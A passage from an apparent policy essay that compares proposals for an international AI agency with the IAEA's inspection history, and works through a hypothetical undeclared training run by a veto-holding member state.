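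The Network's next guidance should provide better evidence, because members plan to focus on agents, where methods are less settled. If Britain drafts a standard that the US government dislikes, the other members cannot order the US institute to use it. They could offer to change it, publish it without American support, or adopt the American version to keep the United States involved. Principal-agent theory can explain why the US institute would side with its government, but orchestration theory better explains how the others might try to persuade it.

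## Proposals for an international AI agency

In May 2023 three of OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligent AI, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke in favour of the idea a few weeks later. Many proposals for an AI agency have since cited the IAEA. Its inspectors have limited access and no power to stop what they find, though some of the agency's admirers seem to assume otherwise.

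### How the nuclear agency divides authority

In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have created an international authority to own or manage dangerous nuclear facilities worldwide. Under the plan, no state could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union rejected it, and the IAEA, founded in 1957, was much weaker than the authority the plan proposed.

Thirty-five states sit on the IAEA's Board of Governors. The outgoing Board picks 13 of them, mostly for their advanced nuclear technology, and the full membership elects the other 22. The Board, with the members' approval, appoints a director general, who serves a four-year term and runs the staff, including the inspectors.

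Most states have agreed to declare all their nuclear material and let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check it. The inspectors weigh and sample the material, and leave cameras and seals to record what happens between visits. They report to the agency's director general, who reports to its Board. If the Board finds that a state has broken its agreement, it tells the state to correct the breach and refers the case to the UN Security Council.

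| Question | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Will a state accept inspection? | The state, by signing an agreement |
| Who inspects? | The IAEA proposes inspectors, and the state may refuse individuals |
| What did the inspectors find? | The inspectors and their laboratories |
| Should they visit an undeclared site? | The director general may ask and the Board may insist, but the state can keep the gate shut |
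| Has the state broken its agreement? | The Board, normally by a majority of those voting |
| What should happen to the state? | The Security Council, where five states have vetoes, or individual governments |

States delegated nuclear inspections to the staff of the International Atomic Energy Agency but kept the power to judge compliance and impose penalties. In November 2003 the agency's director general reported that Iran had hidden nuclear work for many years. The Board of Governors, which is made up of member states, did not find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005, partly because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with it. The Board voted 22 to 1, with 12 abstentions that did not count toward the result.

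IAEA inspectors have the least authority over the agency's most powerful members. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France keep nuclear weapons, and the IAEA may inspect only the civilian facilities that these five countries offer. A limit on AI training would be nearly pointless under similar terms, because the leading AI companies are American and Chinese.

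### Iraq and North Korea

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared material at the Tuwaitha research centre and found it in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at the same centre. Inspectors discovered this only after the Gulf War, when the Security Council gave them access to almost anything.

States wanted the IAEA to check their declarations, and an inspector who entered the building next door would have exceeded the mandate, so it would be unfair to call the agency's focus on declared sites shirking. However, the IAEA had been able since the early 1970s to ask for a special inspection if a state's information seemed inadequate. It had never used this right to look for an undeclared site, and few members seem to have wanted it to.

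In February 1992 the IAEA's Board confirmed that the agency's right to special inspections covered undeclared sites. North Korea tested this within a year. Its inspection agreement took effect in April 1992, and it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces at the plant and sent the dust to laboratories. Plutonium slowly decays into americium, which chemical separation removes, so the ratio of americium to plutonium shows when the separation took place. The samples pointed to several dates instead of one, so North Korea had probably separated more plutonium than it admitted.

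The United States then supplied satellite photographs of two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste. On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, requested a special inspection of both, but North Korea refused. The Board looked at the photographs in a closed session and demanded access. On 12 March North Korea announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the Board referred the case to the Security Council by 28 votes to 2, with China voting against. The Council, where China had a veto, asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions.

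The inspectors had caught a false declaration using a method that North Korea apparently did not expect, and the referral came 51 days after Blix's request. After that, the decisions were up to governments. In 1994 the United States negotiated a freeze of North Korea's reactors and accepted a long delay before anyone inspected the two sites. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006.

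These two cases persuaded states to widen the inspectors' powers. IAEA staff drew up many of the changes and started with those that needed no new authority, such as taking environmental samples in places they could already enter. In May 1997 the Board approved a model for an Additional Protocol. States that accept it must report on much more, from uranium mines to centrifuge workshops, and must usually open other locations at 24 hours' notice. The staff had pushed for this expansion, but states approved it, so it was not mission creep. The process took six years, and each state could still choose whether to accept the protocol, as about 140 have. Iran applied it for some years and then stopped.

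### What the AI proposals would delegate

The proposals range from a forum to something close to the Baruch Plan. Erdélyi and Goldsmith initially proposed an organisation that would bring governments, companies and academics together to discuss AI and set standards, but would not carry out inspections.

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues proposed a body that would certify national regulators. It would check whether a country's authorities enforce minimum standards on AI companies, and would leave regulating the companies to those authorities. Other states would enforce certification by refusing to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and perhaps by refusing to sell those countries advanced chips. The proposal is modelled on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits governments' oversight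 of air safety rather than the airlines themselves.

Aviation also shows how certification can go wrong. Governments generally accept each other's aircraft safety certificates. The US regulator had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and after two crashes killed 346 people, it emerged that the regulator had poorly understood a critical control system. An audit of the country's rules would probably have missed this. But China grounded the plane without waiting for the United States, and other countries followed within days. Certification leaves each state free to stop trusting another's regulator, which is an effective control for states with large markets.

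*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, compares four possible institutions. The one closest to the IAEA would set international standards for dangerous AI models, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance. The IAEA is a reason to be careful about combining these tasks, because a body that inspects against its own standards has a reason to write standards that are easy to inspect. For example, it might require a developer to file a safety plan, which is easy to verify, when the states wanted to know whether the plan works. States could reduce this risk by having one body write the standards and another check compliance.

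Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* would rely on a technical bottleneck instead of inspectors. Customers mostly use powerful models through an application programming interface (API), which the developer controls. The new organisation would license these APIs, and an operator that broke its principles could lose its licence. States, companies, researchers and civil society would share the decisions. States could veto the basic standards but not their enforcement in a particular case, so a government could not use its veto to protect its own company after a violation.

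That is a sensible place to put the veto, but the bottleneck itself is weaker. Bayer concedes that developers could bypass it with unregistered channels or closed systems, and a company that uses a dangerous model only inside its own laboratory needs no public channel. Bayer also wants a mandate limited to catastrophic risk because states disagree about privacy and bias, but suggests that the organisation could later add branches for ethics and human rights. States that joined for the narrow mandate might regard this as mandate creep, even with advance notice, though the expansion would be legitimate if they voted for it.

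The most ambitious proposals would delegate checking compliance with AI training limits to an international agency. Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and Abeyta of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft agreement in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 advanced Nvidia H100s would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The agreement would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or make cheating harder to detect.

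Counting chips is similar to counting plutonium, but judging research is a different kind of task. If a mathematician finds a way to train models with half as many operations, someone has to decide whether publishing it is a violation. An agency that decided such cases would define much of its own mandate in the process.

In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (November 2026), Martin and Kelly argued that states can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argues that AI arms control will fail without a way to check commitments.

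| Design | Likeliest slack | Likeliest creep | Likeliest capture | Main control in the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certifying regulators | Auditing laws but not how officials apply them | Telling countries how to write the rest of their AI law | By states whose markets nobody can afford to lose | Each state decides whom to trade with |
| Setting standards and inspecting | Writing standards that are easy to check | Covering harms that states never named | By companies that supply most of the experts | States can adopt standards without inspections |
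| Licensing access to models | Treating the largest operators gently | Moving into ethics and human rights | By companies that help to run the scheme | Public decisions, appeals and rotating seats |
| Verifying training limits | Accepting innocent explanations to keep access | Deciding which research is dangerous | By the United States and China acting together | Each of the two has reason to expose favours to the other |

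The control in the last row is strong as long as the two governments distrust each other. It would fail if they quietly agreed to overlook each other's violations. Smaller members would then need to choose their own inspectors or have the right to demand an inspection.

### China's organisation and the proposals of autumn 2026

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. The founders include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping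 presented it as an answer to the call of the Global South. Guterres called it a "natural development" of an initiative Xi launched in 2023.

WAICO looks more like an organisation for sharing technology than an IAEA for AI. Its announced aims are to promote cooperation and global governance and to keep AI beneficial, safe and fair, and none of them involves inspecting members. Russia's position also makes an inspectorate unlikely. Its deputy ambassador told the Security Council in September that states should decide on controls over AI at the national level (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*).

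WAICO's aims are so broad that agency slack would be hard to prove, as it is at UNESCO. Capture by the host country is the more obvious risk. If China paid for most of WAICO's training, officials from thirty countries might learn to test AI with Chinese methods, which could then become their national standards without any vote. The members might not object. An outsider would want to see WAICO's budget and the alternatives it had offered to judge whether members had actually chosen those methods.

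In September, a different group of governments asked for more in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), signed by leaders and ministers from countries including Norway, Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. They want companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and want UN members to explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 21 countries and the European Commission had signed by 22 September, but that the United States, China, Britain, Japan and India had not. Kazakhstan, a founder of WAICO, also signed the call.

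The wording is more cautious than it sounds, since to "enable" verification might mean only publishing methods that governments then use on each other. An institution with the seemingly modest power to convene states whenever a model crossed a threshold would first have to decide that the model had crossed it. The authority to make that decision would be the most important in the design, much as the IAEA's inspectors matter mainly because they decide what the samples show.

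*The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney once chaired. The board coordinates national financial regulators but cannot overrule them.

At the Security Council meeting on 23 September, France argued that frontier AI falls within the Council's purview because it makes dangerous expertise easier to obtain, according to the Center on International Cooperation. If other members accepted this, an AI agency could send its findings to the Council. Some developers also asked for outside checks, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who called for systems that would let states assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments,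 as reported in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The US government has refused to cede authority over AI to international bodies. In September, President Trump instead brought together executives who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

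By November, governments were signing texts alongside companies they might have to inspect. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public repository for test methods and results. Companies are to follow standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, and those authorities are to oversee the companies with the participation of independent evaluators. The declaration gives no international body any authority, although the signatories want the Network to help make test results comparable.

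Five of the six governments had also signed the September call. The Paris text may be a first step towards the institution they wanted then, since an inspectorate would need common test methods. It may also show that governments agree much more easily on methods than on who may enter a data centre. Guterres raised the question of access again in Barbados on 23 November, when he urged states to develop a framework within a year and back it with independent, credible oversight, which could mean a panel, an auditor or an inspectorate (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

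### An undeclared training run

Suppose states create an AI agency structured like the IAEA, with a board of 35 governors who decide by a majority of those voting. Members have agreed not to train any model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Country P is a member with a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. A company there fills a building with 2,000 chips that P has not declared and starts training a model.

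If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the chips in the building together do about 7 × 10²² a day and pass the limit after about two weeks. On day 10, another member tells the agency that the chips went to this address. The director general writes to P on day 12, P replies on day 25 that the building serves ordinary customers, and inspectors get inside on day 40.

| Stage | Who learns what | Who may act | Who can block |
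|---|---|---|---|
| Tip | Agency analysts learn of the chips | The director general | The informant, by forbidding use of the tip |
| Letter | P and the company learn that they are under suspicion | P, by explaining or stopping the run | P, by answering slowly |
| Visit | Inspectors see chips, electricity records and perhaps logs | Inspectors, in the rooms P has opened | P, by refusing particular inspectors or declaring rooms secret |
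| Report | Governors learn what the inspectors measured | The director general | The director general, by delaying or softening it |
| Vote | All governments learn the verdict | A majority of the governors who vote | Governors who vote no |
| Penalty | The public probably learns of the dispute | The Security Council or single states | P, by its veto, but only in the Council |

The electricity records show that the chips ran at nearly full load for 40 days, enough for about 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations. That is almost three times the limit, but a busy commercial service could leave similar records. Only the logs could show which it was, and the company says they contain trade secrets. The inspectors can therefore truthfully report either that the records are consistent with a banned training run or that they could not confirm one. A director general who needs P's money and wants to be let in next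 time will be tempted to choose the second, and hardly anyone could prove this slippage. A rule that every inspection report must reach the governors unchanged within a week would remove most of the temptation without favouring either conclusion.

Suppose the report is frank, and the governors vote 14 to 9 against P with 12 abstentions. The finding passes, but it would fail under a two-thirds rule, which would need 16 of the 23 votes cast, or under a rule that required a majority of all 35 governors. P's diplomats would lobby to keep the vote below whichever threshold applied. In the Security Council, P vetoes any sanctions. Other members could still refuse to buy P's AI services, as Trager and colleagues suggest, or stop selling it chips, though they would have few chips to withhold if P designs most of the world's AI chips.

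P has the most power before the vote, when it decides whether to admit inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this problem more boldly. Any member may demand a challenge inspection of another, and the executive council can stop it only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. Under the same rule, P would need 27 votes on a board of 35 to keep inspectors out. But no state has ever demanded a challenge inspection, perhaps because a mistaken accuser looks foolish and can expect an inspection in return.

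Delay would also help P more than it helped North Korea. The IAEA took 51 days to go from formal request to referral, and the plutonium was still in North Korea. In 51 days P's company could complete three runs at the limit, copy the finished models onto drives and wipe the building's machines. An AI agency would therefore need something more like the IAEA's cameras and seals, such as devices that continuously record what chips are doing. Much of the authority would then pass to the devices' designers, and members would want to inspect the devices as closely as any data centre.

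### Too little control or too much

Some people fear that states could not control a powerful AI agency. Its inspectors would have to work in secret to protect commercial and military information, and AI changes so fast that only the agency's staff might understand how the rules applied.

Secrecy protects an inspector who is too lenient much better than one who is too harsh. The inspected member's officials would accompany the inspectors and complain loudly about any unfairness. If the inspectors overlooked something, that member would keep quiet, and the other members would never find out. Secrecy is therefore a stronger reason to worry about shirking than about the agency persecuting its members. The IAEA guards against some errors by sending environmental samples to laboratories in several countries. An AI agency could similarly have inspectors of different nationalities analyse the same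 logs separately, without releasing them to every government.

Fast technical change is a more serious difficulty. Suppose an agency limits training runs to 10²⁴ operations, and developers learn each year to train an equally capable model with a third of the operations. After three years, a run at the limit would produce a model that would have needed 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations at the start, so the limit would permit models that states had meant to prevent. If changing the limit took six years, as it did to widen the nuclear inspectors' powers after Iraq, a run at the limit would by then be equivalent to one 729 times as large at the start.

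States would then be tempted to let the agency change the limit itself, which would give its staff power over what each company could do. States could restrict this power with a rule like the ceiling on discretion in economic models of delegation. For example, the agency might be allowed to lower the limit by up to a factor of ten, with each change expiring after a year unless the governors renewed it. Without such a rule, an agency that could not keep up would not harm its members, but it would not protect anyone either.

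Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's diplomatic academy, thinks states are unlikely to create an AI version of the IAEA, because the spread of the technology is hard to control, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026). This is a good objection to tracking finished models, which anyone can copy, but a weaker one to tracking advanced chips, which few companies can make.

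The opposite fear is that great powers would control the agency too tightly, and the IAEA's history supports this fear more. The five recognised nuclear powers exempted their own weapons from inspection. In 2004 South Korea, a US ally, admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it almost to weapons grade. The IAEA's Board expressed serious concern but, unlike in Iran's case, never formally found non-compliance. South Korea cooperated and its quantities were far smaller than Iran's, so the different treatment may have been fair, but the Board was also free to decide on political grounds.

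But great powers have found it harder to control what the inspectors say. In March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then director general of the IAEA, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, and that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium in Niger were not authentic. The United States could not change this finding, but it invaded Iraq less than two weeks later. It later opposed a third term for ElBaradei, but almost no other government supported this, and he kept his post, unlike José Bustani at the chemical weapons organisation.

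A similar division seems likely for AI. The United States and China would find it hard to dictate a technical finding to a mixed team of inspectors whose director general was secure in office, but they could easily decide whether an inspection happened and what followed from it. They could also stay out, and the agency could then inspect only about a tenth of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters. If both joined, each would want strong inspections abroad and weak ones at home. Inspectors would probably get as much access in each country as the more reluctant government would allow.
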